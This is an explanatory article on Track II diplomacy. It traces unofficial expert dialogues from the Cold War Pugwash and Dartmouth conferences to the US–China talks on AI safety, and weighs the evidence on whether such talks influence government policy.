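# Track II diplomacy, from Pugwash to the US–China dialogues on AI safety

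## What Track II diplomacy is and how it is meant to work

Track II diplomacy is unofficial dialogue between experts, scientists or former officials of rival states. Participants speak only for themselves and cannot commit their governments, though some know ministers well and a few have been ministers. They work on problems that divide their governments, from arms control to trade, and hope that officials will later take up their ideas. American and Soviet participants met this way at the Pugwash and Dartmouth Conferences during the Cold War, and American and Chinese experts now do so to discuss artificial intelligence.

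Official talks between governments are called Track I. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials meet with unofficial experts but attend in a private capacity.

Read broadly, "unofficial" would also cover business contacts, student exchanges and church visits. Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, a study of security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, narrowed Track II to "unofficial policy dialogue focused on problem solving" among people with some access to policymakers. This excludes ordinary scientific conferences, which are meant to report results, whether or not officials hear of them. It also excludes public campaigns, whose organisers already hold a conclusion and press it on voters and the media. Track II participants try to find out whether there is a conclusion both sides could accept, and their audience is a small number of people in government.

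A back channel is harder to tell apart from Track II, because from outside both can look like a few people meeting in a hotel without press. Governments use a back channel to exchange private messages they can later deny, so whoever carries the message is acting on a government's instructions, while a Track II participant is not. One can turn into the other, though. The Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians began as a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative and ended in 1993 as a full negotiation between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Kaye thinks Oslo has given people the wrong picture of Track II, since most dialogues have no settlement to negotiate. In a book reviewed in Middle East Quarterly's *Track-II Diplomacy* (2004), two Israeli and two Palestinian veterans of Track II talks distinguish "hard" talks, which help to start negotiations, from "soft" ones, in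 which the parties get to know each other's views.

### Where the name came from

Track II diplomacy was practised before it had a name. Joseph Montville, in *Track II Diplomacy*, dates the term to a week-long meeting in 1980 at the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre in California. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and President Carter had responded by halting cultural and educational exchanges. About 40 people came to Esalen to discuss whether private contacts with Soviet citizens had any value. Montville, then a US diplomat, was asked why he had come. He replied that his own work was "Track One diplomacy" and that the others in the room were doing "Track Two diplomacy".

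The phrase first appeared in print in Davidson and Montville (1981), *Foreign Policy According to Freud*, in the winter 1981–82 issue of *Foreign Policy*. William Davidson was a psychiatrist, and the original definition reflects this. As quoted in Montville's *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), it described the activity as "strategically optimistic, based on best case analysis", and assumed that people respond to good will and reasonableness. Under Montville's more sober 1987 definition, Track II was "in no way a substitute" for official relations. It would help leaders by exploring solutions out of public view, and would educate public opinion so that leaders could more safely take risks for peace. Later writers on security dialogues have mostly kept the private exploration and dropped the public education, which is why Kaye's definition, unlike Montville's, has no room for a public campaign.

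### From the invitation to the briefing

A convenor, usually a think tank or a university, begins by choosing participants. When the Aspen Strategy Group and the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School held a dialogue in San Francisco in November 2023, the delegations consisted of former government officials, academics and business leaders, according to the Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2023*. That mix is typical. Former officials are valuable because they know which ideas a ministry would refuse outright and can rule them out early. Their old colleagues also take their calls. Some former officials go back into government. Kaye's later monograph for RAND, *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), cites a Pakistani general who took part in several dialogues and then became ambassador to the United States.

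For that reason Kaye advises organisers to consider inviting even people who are hostile to the process, since some of them may hold high office one day. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, instead recommend participants who will engage constructively. A friendly group will produce more ideas, but a difficult one gives a better sense of how those ideas would fare in the participants' own countries.

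Next come the rules of the room. Guest and colleagues suggest a "Chatham House" rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it, and they raise the option of keeping some or all of the names secret as well. The point is to let a retired general wonder aloud about something without reading it under his name the next day. They also expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American ones do, which may limit what those participants can say. (Presumably it also gives an idea a shorter distance to go in Beijing than in Washington.)

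One meeting rarely achieves much. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former US official who has spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the US–China Track II on AI and national security, describes its progress as "very jagged", with some rounds that seem to go nowhere followed by jumps in productivity. Meeting repeatedly lets participants learn what their counterparts mean by a word and how much influence they really have at home. Convenors therefore have to decide how many newcomers to admit each time. Guest and colleagues note that turnover creates more relationships but weaker ones than a fixed group does, and they expect the right balance to vary by case.

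Some groups then write a joint paper or public summary, which can show experts on each side that the other side is worried too. That weakens the excuse that nobody else would reciprocate a precaution. Randa Slim, who moderates a Middle East dialogue, told The Washington Diplomat that her group posts public memos and places its ideas in opinion pieces because she wants them in "as many spaces as possible". But when people have to agree on the wording of a text, they start to negotiate. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy who attended several AI dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, considers it an advantage that participants don't feel they need to reach a consensus that would become public.

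Whether or not a dialogue produces a paper, it can influence policy only if someone tells the government what was discussed. Kaye found a formal arrangement for this in South East Asia but none in the Middle East or South Asia, where participants briefed officials they happened to know or wrote articles in the hope of reaching them. Getting ideas to the government therefore often depends on personal contacts.

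Officials listen to Track II participants partly because they lack time, according to R. David Edelman, another former US official in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. In the same Brookings conversation, he says people in government cannot sit through "100-hour dialogues" or write "50-page studies of every element" of a problem, so they rely on outsiders with deep expertise to suggest directions, including more creative ones than officials would find themselves. He adds that these outsiders supply ideas rather than policies, and he does not think Track II can ever claim more access than Track I.

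The other reason is that governments keep "total deniability". An official who proposes a limit on some weapon has told the other side what his government might accept, and cannot easily take it back. If the proposal leaks, opponents at home will call it weakness. Montville mentioned in his 1987 definition that leaders need to look strong in front of an enemy. When a professor proposes the same limit, officials can pick up the part they like or, if the proposal goes badly, say that their government never made an offer.

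The drawback of deniability is that listeners cannot tell whether an idea has official backing. As US Secretary of State in the 1980s, George Shultz was wary of Track II partly because he feared it would "confuse others as to where the United States stood". He changed his mind after leaving government and joining some of these discussions.

### Transfer and its three links

Scholars use the word transfer for the passage of an idea from an unofficial meeting into a government's thinking or decisions. Inclusive Peace (2023), drawing on 24 interviews and three workshops about peace efforts in Yemen and Syria, divides the subject into what passes, who receives it and how. To judge whether a dialogue mattered, one also has to ask what the recipient did differently. That gives a chain of three links:

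1. An idea arises in the meeting, or matures there.
2. The idea reaches someone who decides.
3. The idea changes the decision.

Any of these can fail. Participants may recite national positions and learn nothing new, or leave with a worse opinion of each other, as Kaye reports happened in some dialogues. They may have a good idea but no way to reach a minister, or they may reach one who loses office soon afterwards. The minister may also listen to them and still do what the ministry had already planned.

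The links also need different kinds of evidence. Participants can testify that an idea came up, though a dated paper is stronger evidence, and officials can confirm that they heard it. Showing that the idea changed the decision is much harder, because it requires some knowledge of what the government would have done otherwise. Kaye notes, for example, that India and Pakistan came to notify each other of ballistic missile tests after Track II groups had discussed the measure. This sequence suggests that the discussions may have had an influence, but two nuclear-armed neighbours have an obvious reason to warn each other about missile launches and might have agreed to do so without Track II.

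Kaye's scheme also has three stages, but it differs from this one in the second. In hers, participants first learn to think in new terms, then spread those terms through the media, parliaments and civic groups, and finally the terms affect policy. She found that the second stage was often the weak point. Spreading new terms matters less where a handful of people make the decision, as with military contacts between Washington and Beijing.

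### How the US–China military talks resumed, 2022–23

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China's foreign ministry responded on 5 August with *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The ministry cancelled talks between US and Chinese theatre commanders (the officers who run each side's forces in a region), the Defense Policy Coordination Talks between the two countries' defence establishments, and meetings on safety at sea held under a maritime agreement.

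Sarah Beran, a former top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told NPR in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about the level and topics of renewed military contacts. Officials then negotiated through formal channels. On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed to resume high-level military communication, the policy coordination talks, the maritime meetings and telephone calls between theatre commanders, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The coordination talks took place at the Pentagon the following January, as Kuramitsu (2024) reports in *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

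This looks like a complete chain with an unusual beginning. Beran's "we" appears to mean officials, so the ideas started inside the US government, were tried out in the unofficial meetings, and came back. If the idea link holds, it is only in the weaker sense that the idea matured in those meetings, and NPR describes this kind of use as close to a back channel. The Wire China (2024) reported a similar case from early November 2023, when Pentagon and White House officials asked a group of retired senior American officers to sound out the Chinese counterparts they were meeting in Beijing a week before the summit.

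The second link is hardly in doubt on the American side, since the officials who floated the ideas also ran the negotiation. Beran did not say whether the Chinese participants reported to anyone influential.

It is hard to credit Track II meetings with the decision to resume US–China military talks, because several other things were pushing the same way in the autumn of 2023. Li Shangfu, China's defence minister, had been under US sanctions since 2018 over arms purchases from Russia. In *Why the US must revoke sanctions on China's defence minister*, Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University had argued that the sanctions made dialogue impossible even if the Chinese military wanted it. Beijing dismissed Li on 24 October, and The Japan Times (2023) observed at once that this opened a way to resume high-level talks. Two days later the Associated Press published *China and U.S. appear to restart military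 talks* (2023). The Washington Times (2023) reported that by 30 October General Zhang Youxia was saying in public that China's armed forces would resume contacts. The retired officers' November trip therefore came too late to have started the thaw, though earlier meetings may have helped.

Chivvis and Hsia (2026), who interviewed 33 former Biden officials for *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, credit official contacts with preparing the summit, namely high-level visits and the private channel between Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat. They warn that their interviewees may have flattered themselves, and that a definitive account of Beijing's side must wait for Chinese records. The same caution applies to Beran, who was speaking from memory about three years later, as the incoming president of an organisation that runs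 Track II dialogues. According to her U.S. Chamber of Commerce speaker biography, she was at the State Department from 2021 to 2023, so she had not yet joined the National Security Council when China cut off the talks.

She credits the dialogues with helping to work out the form of the talks, but does not say that they persuaded China to return. Even the form may have needed little working out, because Biden and Xi restored nearly the same items that Beijing had cancelled. Her account is good evidence that US officials found unofficial meetings useful for trying out an agenda, but not that the talks would have stayed frozen without them.

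People who know Track II well draw three conclusions from cases like this. Some think it prepares agreements. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in dialogues on military AI, told NPR that a later US–China agreement on AI and nuclear weapons was possible only because of years of quiet unofficial talks. Others think it adds little, or does harm in the way Shultz once feared; Hass says he has met scepticism about it both inside government and since leaving. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thinks it helps only when governments want it to. He told NPR that such dialogues can buy time and prepare the ground, but need some government support on both sides and cannot make up for a lack of leadership. If Shanahan is right, there should be cases where an unofficial idea persuaded a government that was not already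 looking for it. Those cases should be rare if Kennedy is right, and most successes should look like the one Beran describes.

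## The case that unofficial talks helped in the Cold War

The best-known evidence for Shanahan's view comes from the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The conferences began with a statement that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955 and that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton, according to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse 2020), the introduction to a volume of archival studies. The Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended that meeting and three of the next five. After the 1960 meeting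 in Moscow, China sent nobody until 1985.

A small committee decided whom to invite to Pugwash conferences. Participants circulated papers in advance and discussed them for three to five days under the Chatham House rule. The organisers also set aside small rooms for private conversations and left plenty of time for dinners, concerts and walks. Time reported that at the 1969 conference in Sochi, the American scholar Marshall Shulman taught a leading Soviet physicist, Mikhail Millionshchikov, to throw a Frisbee behind the hotel. In 1995 Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat, its longtime secretary-general, shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics. The prize is good evidence that people respected Pugwash, but not that its discussions influenced official policy.

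### Delegates with instructions

The Soviet participants were not free to say what they liked. Fabian Lüscher, who studied the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences for Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), found that the Communist Party leadership approved the delegation to the first meeting. It consisted of three scientists and Vladimir Pavlichenko, officially an interpreter, who also monitored the meeting for the KGB. For the second conference, in Quebec in 1958, the delegates carried twelve pages of directives to "mobilize scientists to fight" for a ban on nuclear weapons and to bring up Sputnik. Back home, they assured the authorities that they had kept to the party line.

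Many Americans concluded that Pugwash was a Soviet instrument. A 1961 staff report for a Senate subcommittee called it a communist front. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, refused to have Johnson send the customary greeting to the 1964 conference. His hostility affected how Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, acted at the next conference. Feld wrote afterward that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than usual because he felt that Washington was treating the meeting as a test. American scientists could say what they liked, but some also adjusted what they said to suit their government. Soviet hawks suspected Pugwash of serving Western imperialism, according to an H-Diplo review of recent scholarship.

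Advocates reply that the party reads the reports of delegates it trusts. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". In a centralised dictatorship, very few people may talk to foreigners, but those few can easily reach the leadership, whereas an American professor can criticise the president freely but may never get a hearing. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista (1999) drew on Russian archives and interviews to argue that unofficial contacts sometimes played a "crucial role" in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

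Lüscher's files contain a good example, with each step documented from a suggestion at an unofficial meeting to a decision by the Soviet leadership. At the Quebec meeting, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born American physicist, suggested private disarmament talks among ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists. Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the Soviet delegation, took the idea to Khrushchev in June 1958 with the support of the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and the party leadership approved it within the month. The talks took place in Moscow at the end of 1960 and grew into a standing Soviet–American study group. However, the leadership had approved only another unofficial meeting.

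The short route could also work against an idea. In September 1959 Szilard sent Khrushchev a paper defending the "balance of terror", in which each side is safe because each can destroy the other. Topchiev passed it on to the party's Central Committee with a note in which he called it a "cynical price list of cities" and advised against publication. Lüscher sees some independence in Topchiev's willingness to forward a paper that contradicted official policy, but the note also gave the committee a reason to ignore it. Khrushchev never answered.

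### Sealed boxes for a test ban, 1962–63

By 1962, negotiations for a nuclear test ban treaty had stalled over inspections. Readings from distant seismographs often didn't show whether a tremor came from an underground bomb test or an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

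At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed getting round this with a large system of automatic recording stations. Their joint statement, which the Federation of American Scientists described in its newsletter, called for sealed, unmanned instruments. An international authority would periodically receive these "black boxes" and analyse the records. If the seals held, the host country could not tamper with the data, and fewer foreigners would need to travel around the country.

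Governments took notice within weeks. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said that if the boxes could bring a test ban nearer, the West was "only too anxious" to use them, according to a November 1962 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. By 19 December Moscow had proposed placing three boxes on Soviet territory and giving international personnel access to them, according to an exchange in the British Parliament recorded in Hansard (1962). In January 1963 it also agreed once more to three inspections a year. Advocates see this as an especially clear case of an idea moving from unofficial talks to official ones, since six scientists signed a statement in September and the Soviet government was negotiating on the basis of it by December.

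The other two links are weaker. American negotiators had already suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to manned posts and inspectors, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out at the time. Pugwash added a larger version of the idea with Soviet signatures on it, so Moscow could now adopt the scheme without appearing to accept an American demand. But the scientists had described a large network, and Moscow offered only three unmanned stations.

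The boxes did not settle the argument about inspectors either. The British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that unmanned stations could help but "could not identify all seismic events", so some inspection would still be necessary. Washington took the same view. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, it lowered its demand from ten or more inspections a year to seven, while Moscow would not accept more than three. Moscow had also offered three in 1960, so its return to that number can be explained without Pugwash.

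In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside each other's territory. They left out underground tests because they had not agreed on how to check them, so the treaty did not need black boxes. There are also other explanations for its timing. In the closing commentary of the Kraft and Sachse volume, Evangelista notes that both superpowers wanted better relations after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, and he credits public outcry with making governments deal with radioactive fallout. The black-box statement probably did change what Moscow offered for a few months, but it is much harder to argue that it changed the treaty.

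### The argument against missile defence, 1964–72

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Many American scientists wanted a treaty to limit them. They reasoned that each side refrained from attacking because the other could still hit back. If one side built a defence, its rival would have to worry that a surprise attack would destroy many of its missiles and that the defence would stop the rest. The rival would therefore build more missiles, or fit them with decoys, which cost less than the interceptors needed to deal with them. Both sides would spend more without becoming safer, and in a crisis each would have a stronger reason to fire first.

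Soviet officials found this argument hard to accept because their public policy was complete disarmament and they would have to regard their own vulnerability as useful. The argument also rested on the same balance of terror that Topchiev had found distasteful in Szilard's paper.

The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, says the effort to persuade the Soviets began in 1964, when American scientists told Soviet colleagues that ABMs would fail against a determined opponent and speed up the arms race, and proposed a treaty. Such conversations took place both at Pugwash and in the smaller study group that had grown out of Szilard's suggestion. They had not persuaded the Soviet leadership by June 1967, when Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin rejected the same argument from President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin thought that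 defences saved lives and that offensive weapons were the ones to limit. But in May 1972 the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with at most 100 interceptors at each.

Von Hippel says that two Soviet scientists helped change their government's mind: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the fusion programme, and Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy. His account is somewhat more plausible because Kosygin had rejected the argument when the American president made it at Glassboro. Official persuasion alone had not been enough, and the same argument might have carried more weight from Soviet scientists. But Kosygin's refusal also shows that unofficial persuasion, if it worked at all, worked slowly.

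Some testimony comes from the people who were persuaded. In 1983, after President Reagan proposed a new missile defence, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel then chaired. He recalls in *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms-Control Advisers*, published in Physics Today, that they credited American physicists with convincing senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and counterproductive. People rarely volunteer that a rival changed their minds, so this is better evidence than the Americans' own recollections. Still, the Soviet scientists were asking for help against Reagan's plan, so they had good reason to remind their colleagues of the earlier argument. The letter also concerns what physicists came to believe, so it supports only the first link and part of the second.

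Evidence on the Soviet government's decision is thinner. A draft report to the Academy's leadership in 1972, preserved among Millionshchikov's papers, lists the ABM Treaty among the agreements that resulted from Pugwash proposals, along with the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Seabed Treaty and the first agreement limiting strategic missiles. The length of the list suggests that the drafters counted every treaty on a subject that Pugwash had discussed. Pugwash (1964) had made a similarly questionable claim in its own newsletter. It expressed "little doubt" that conference discussions had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal of 1962, but one of the two discussions it singled out took place in 1963, after the proposal.

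Scholars give the scientists credit on firmer grounds, but they disagree about how the influence worked. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributes the shared practice of arms control largely to an American "epistemic community". This is a network of experts who share beliefs about how a problem works and whose knowledge policymakers treat as authoritative. Its members devised a negotiating agenda and thought through American bargaining positions on ABMs, and Adler says they were also "instrumental in transmitting arms control ideas to the Soviet Union". Only that transmission was Track II, since the rest was advice to their own government, which they could have given without meeting any Russians.

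Evangelista objects to calling Pugwash an epistemic community because the experts did not agree. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, both senior scientists in the wartime bomb project, took opposite sides on missile defence. A Soviet official who wanted an American expert's support for building anti-ballistic missiles could have cited Teller. On this view, the science did not settle the question, so something else must explain which scientists Moscow listened to.

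Money and strategy are the obvious other explanations for Soviet interest in a treaty. Missile interceptors were expensive and did not work well. By 1969 the United States had decided to deploy its own, so Moscow faced a race against a rival with better electronics. Soviet planners could have concluded, without any influence from Pugwash, that a treaty would cost less.

This is still the Pugwash episode that best supports Shanahan. The idea was foreign to Soviet thinking and came from outside, and Moscow at first refused but later signed a treaty that embodied it. Cost and the American programme, rather than the scientists, probably created the Soviet interest in a limit. Once that interest existed, the scientists probably helped as trusted advisers who could explain to Soviet leaders why a limit was safe. Nobody has been able to show whether those leaders would have reached the same treaty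 without them, perhaps a few years later.

### A contact that failed: Vietnam, 1967

The Pugwash initiative with the closest ties to power, an attempt to open peace talks between Washington and Hanoi, was not the most successful. In the summer of 1967, Herbert Marcovich, a French Pugwash scientist, and Raymond Aubrac, a former leader of the French Resistance, offered to act as intermediaries. *Raymond Aubrac and Pugwash* (2012) recounts that Aubrac was a friend of Ho Chi Minh. Their American contact was Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and government consultant.

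According to the *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4*, part of the US Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, by the middle of 1967 an end to American bombing seemed to be Hanoi's only condition for talks. On 17 and 18 August, Kissinger gave the two Frenchmen an official offer to stop the bombing if this would "lead promptly to productive discussions" and if North Vietnam did not take advantage of the pause. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that they agreed to deliver it, although they thought the word "if" too conditional. Within days American aircraft were bombing Hanoi heavily, and the North Vietnamese refused the Frenchmen visas. Messages continued to pass through Hanoi's representative in Paris until October, when the exchange broke down. Direct talks did not begin until the following spring.

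The initiative had started as Track II, but by then it was a back channel, because Kissinger was passing on his government's words. It reached both Ho Chi Minh and Johnson, so it had far better access than the scientists who discussed ABMs. It failed because neither government would take the first step without a promise from the other, and because Washington kept bombing while it waited for an answer. Aubrac still remembered the episode as "one good chapter in my life", so participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to results.

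### Dartmouth and the Tajik civil war, 1993–97

Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, founded the Dartmouth Conference in 1960 as a meeting of prominent American and Soviet citizens, and named it after Dartmouth College, which hosted the first one. He also carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963. The conference shared many members with Pugwash but paid more attention to regional conflicts, especially in the Middle East, and it set up smaller task forces that could keep working on one subject.

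Harold Saunders, a former US diplomat who co-chaired the Dartmouth Conference in the 1980s, used it to develop a method he called sustained dialogue. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly (2001), he thought diplomats paid too much attention to the "strategic chess game between states" and too little to everything else that passes between two hostile groups. He argued that changing the relationship between such groups takes continuous contact. The publisher's summary of James Voorhees's *Dialogue Sustained*, a history of the conference, calls the conference's impact "substantial" but impossible to measure precisely.

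The strongest evidence for the method comes from after the Cold War. Tajikistan became independent in 1991 and soon fell into civil war between a government of former communists and an opposition of Islamists, democrats and nationalists. In 1993 American and Russian members of the Dartmouth Conference began bringing people from both sides together in the Inter-Tajik Dialogue, which had met six times by March 1994. A month later the United Nations opened official negotiations in Moscow. Three of the delegates, one from the government and two from the opposition, had taken part in the Dialogue, according to Conciliation Resources' *Inter-Tajik Dialogue*.

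That account also quotes a senior Tajik official who was involved in the government's decision to negotiate. After six meetings, the official said, "it was no longer possible to argue credibly" that the two sides could not negotiate. Neither Pugwash episode has testimony this direct on the third link. The meetings removed an excuse for not negotiating simply by taking place, whatever ideas came up in them. Conciliation Resources concedes that the government was also under sustained diplomatic pressure and knew that the war was becoming more costly, and that it is hard to tell which of these factors mattered most.

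The official was speaking about the start of negotiations in 1994. The UN mediated for three more years before the parties signed a peace accord on 27 June 1997. The UK government's *Tajikistan case study* argues that outside powers pushed the Tajik government into an agreement after 1996, and that the Dartmouth meetings offered them only informal, indirect influence. The two accounts can be reconciled because they concern different decisions. The Dialogue may well have helped persuade the parties to start negotiations, while foreign pressure got them to sign.

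The U.S. Institute of Peace (2023) also says the unofficial channels were effective before official talks began and helped bring about the accord. It is more critical of the accord itself, which ended the war and let refugees go home but did not produce balanced power-sharing or an inclusive peace. The Dialogue, hosted by Americans and Russians, also had an advantage that Pugwash lacked. Its participants came from the two sides of a shooting war, and some went straight into the official negotiations, so they did not have to persuade a distant leadership to take up an abstract argument about stability.

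## The case that Track II adds little or does harm, and what studies found

Sceptics can accept the Tajikistan story and still doubt Track II, because they object to how people choose and tell such stories. Most success stories come from people with a stake in them. Among the people who gave NPR its recent examples, Shanahan takes part in dialogues and Beran was about to run an organisation that convenes them. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, admits in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that "self promotion" makes some of the claims hard to evaluate. It has a stake too, because it has backed several US–China dialogues, including the Brookings one on AI.

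Officials occasionally confirm the scientists' account. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, credited Pugwash with a breakthrough over the black boxes. Their testimony is better evidence than the scientists' own claims, although Wiesner had attended Pugwash before he joined the government.

Even a complete record of who told what to whom would not settle who deserves credit for a policy, a difficulty social scientists call the attribution problem. Henry Kissinger went to several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s. Through those contacts he visited Prague in 1967, where Antonín Šnejdárek, who was involved with both Pugwash and Czech intelligence, told him that Moscow was worried about a rapprochement between Washington and Beijing. Kissinger was national security adviser by 1969 and later helped bring about that rapprochement.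 The historian Niall Ferguson thinks Kissinger got the idea through Pugwash. Founders Pledge doubts that anyone can be confident of this, since Kissinger knew the history of European power balances and the opportunity may have been obvious to anyone in his job.

Failed dialogues mostly go unrecorded. In *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, a report from Inclusive Peace, Paffenholz and Hashem (2022) found that very few of the organisations running talks on Yemen and Syria publish much about their participants or results. Some organisers discussed their programmes in interviews but would not let the researchers quote or even summarise their comments, because the organisers had to protect participants from reprisals and were competing with one another. In *Tracking for peace*, a study of Israeli participants, De Vries and Maoz note that researchers have rarely examined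 whether the many Israeli–Palestinian meetings had any political effect.

Kaye's RAND monograph comes closest to a full count. She estimates that organisers held about 100 Track II events on Middle Eastern security during the 1990s, with some 750 participants, about 200 of them from the military. She lists few results. Track II ideas influenced parts of the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, and a Gulf group's proposal for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction reached official discussions in the Arab League. She concludes that such dialogues "rarely lead to dramatic policy shifts".

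Defenders can reply that a low success rate is tolerable when meetings are cheap. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of a session at $100,000 to $300,000, so a hundred sessions would cost $10 million to $30 million, which is little to pay for a few useful clauses in a peace treaty. But this argument holds only if the other meetings do no harm.

### Changed minds, unchanged governments

Kaye found that dialogues in both regions taught thousands of officers and civilians the basic concepts of arms control, which few people there had known before the 1990s. Senior Iranian advisers used the Track II groups' language in talks they gave. But in the Middle East, the ideas mostly stayed among people who had attended the meetings.

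*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review of research for the U.S. Institute of Peace, describes a problem with inviting more influential people that the political scientist Herman Kraft named the "autonomy dilemma". Participants close to a government have better information and more influence, but they think less critically. A retired general who still advises the defence ministry can easily take an idea there, but he is less likely to come up with one that the ministry would dislike.

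Sceptics may also miss some successes, because governments have little reason to say where they got an idea. In one of Kaye's South Asian cases, Indian policymakers attended workshops where outsiders proposed an organisation to monitor India and Pakistan's confidence-building measures. The Indians later repackaged the proposal as their own initiative.

### Talk in place of policy

A dialogue can also let officials appear to be acting on a problem. In 2016, after Syrian women had campaigned for a part in the peace process, the office of the UN envoy set up a Women's Advisory Board. Critics objected that its members could advise but did not sit in the negotiating delegations. Paffenholz and Hashem's interviewees thought many initiatives were cosmetic, especially those for women. Still, women later made up 28 per cent of the delegates to the committee on Syria's constitution, so the board did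 not permanently replace seats for women as delegates.

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that US policymakers sometimes complain that Washington has to make concessions to Beijing just to get a dialogue. It cites Republicans on the House select committee on China and an interview with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. This argument is stronger against official talks than against Track II, because a university cannot lift tariffs or sanctions.

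Unofficial talks can hinder official ones if the other side treats them as a rival channel. Founders Pledge therefore advises organisers to keep their governments informed. American organisers also have to consider the Logan Act of 1799, which criminalises some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments. Founders Pledge also argues that unofficial talks can preserve progress when a new president has no interest in cooperation. Outgoing officials can join the dialogue, so the administration elected four years later need not start from nothing.

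### Delegates who report home

People who fund and run talks with China openly acknowledge the risk that Chinese delegates will carry the state's message or collect intelligence. Founders Pledge calls the delegates' ties to the party-state "well-known" and says they often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions. Its summary for donors lists spying, false claims about military strength and influence operations among the risks. A delegate's roles can be especially hard to separate in AI. Guest and colleagues give the example of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops advanced models and gets its money from the central and city governments.

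Organisers answer that they expect this and can use it. A former US official in a dialogue on AI and biological risks told the news site DefenseScoop that he was sure someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. "That's okay," he said. "We actually want to impart information." If the aim is to convince Beijing that an American programme is defensive, an intelligence report may do that faster than an academic's memo. American participants also brief their own officials, and both sides generally know it.

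This is a good answer for messages the Americans want to send, but it does not help them judge what they hear. Reuters reported that in a US–China nuclear dialogue run by the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, Chinese delegates offered reassurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. A government would want its delegates to say this whether or not it meant it, so the statement alone is weak evidence. Founders Pledge recommends debriefing participants after each meeting and checking what they heard against other sources, such as satellite images. It concedes that checking is harder for software, which leaves fewer visible traces than missiles do. American participants will therefore often have to take a claim about AI on trust or set it aside.

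Guest and colleagues nevertheless advise against excluding Chinese participants because of their government ties. They also worry that American participants' careers or credibility could suffer if people at home thought they were dealing improperly with an adversary. Inviting experts from other countries might make the meetings less controversial.

### What an AI dialogue could leak

Participants in an AI dialogue can give away dangerous information just by discussing the agenda. Guest and Williams studied this problem for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. One of their concerns is "proliferation", the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use capabilities, such as writing code that could be used in a cyberattack. The other is "unintended capabilities disclosure", when someone reveals, against a government's wishes, how capable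 its country's AI systems already are.

Proliferation is hard to rule out because some safety techniques also make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. This makes the model easier to control, and therefore more useful to whoever controls it, which could be a rival's armed forces. An expert who explained an unpublished way of doing this would help the other side make its models more useful as well as safer.

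A participant might disclose information deliberately, hoping to build trust, or accidentally, while discussing which research areas a company was investing in. A rival that learned of a weakness in the AI running a country's critical infrastructure would know what to attack. Guest and Williams are less sure that disclosure would speed up a race to build more powerful AI. They cite one mathematical model in which knowing more about rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which this is true only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning.

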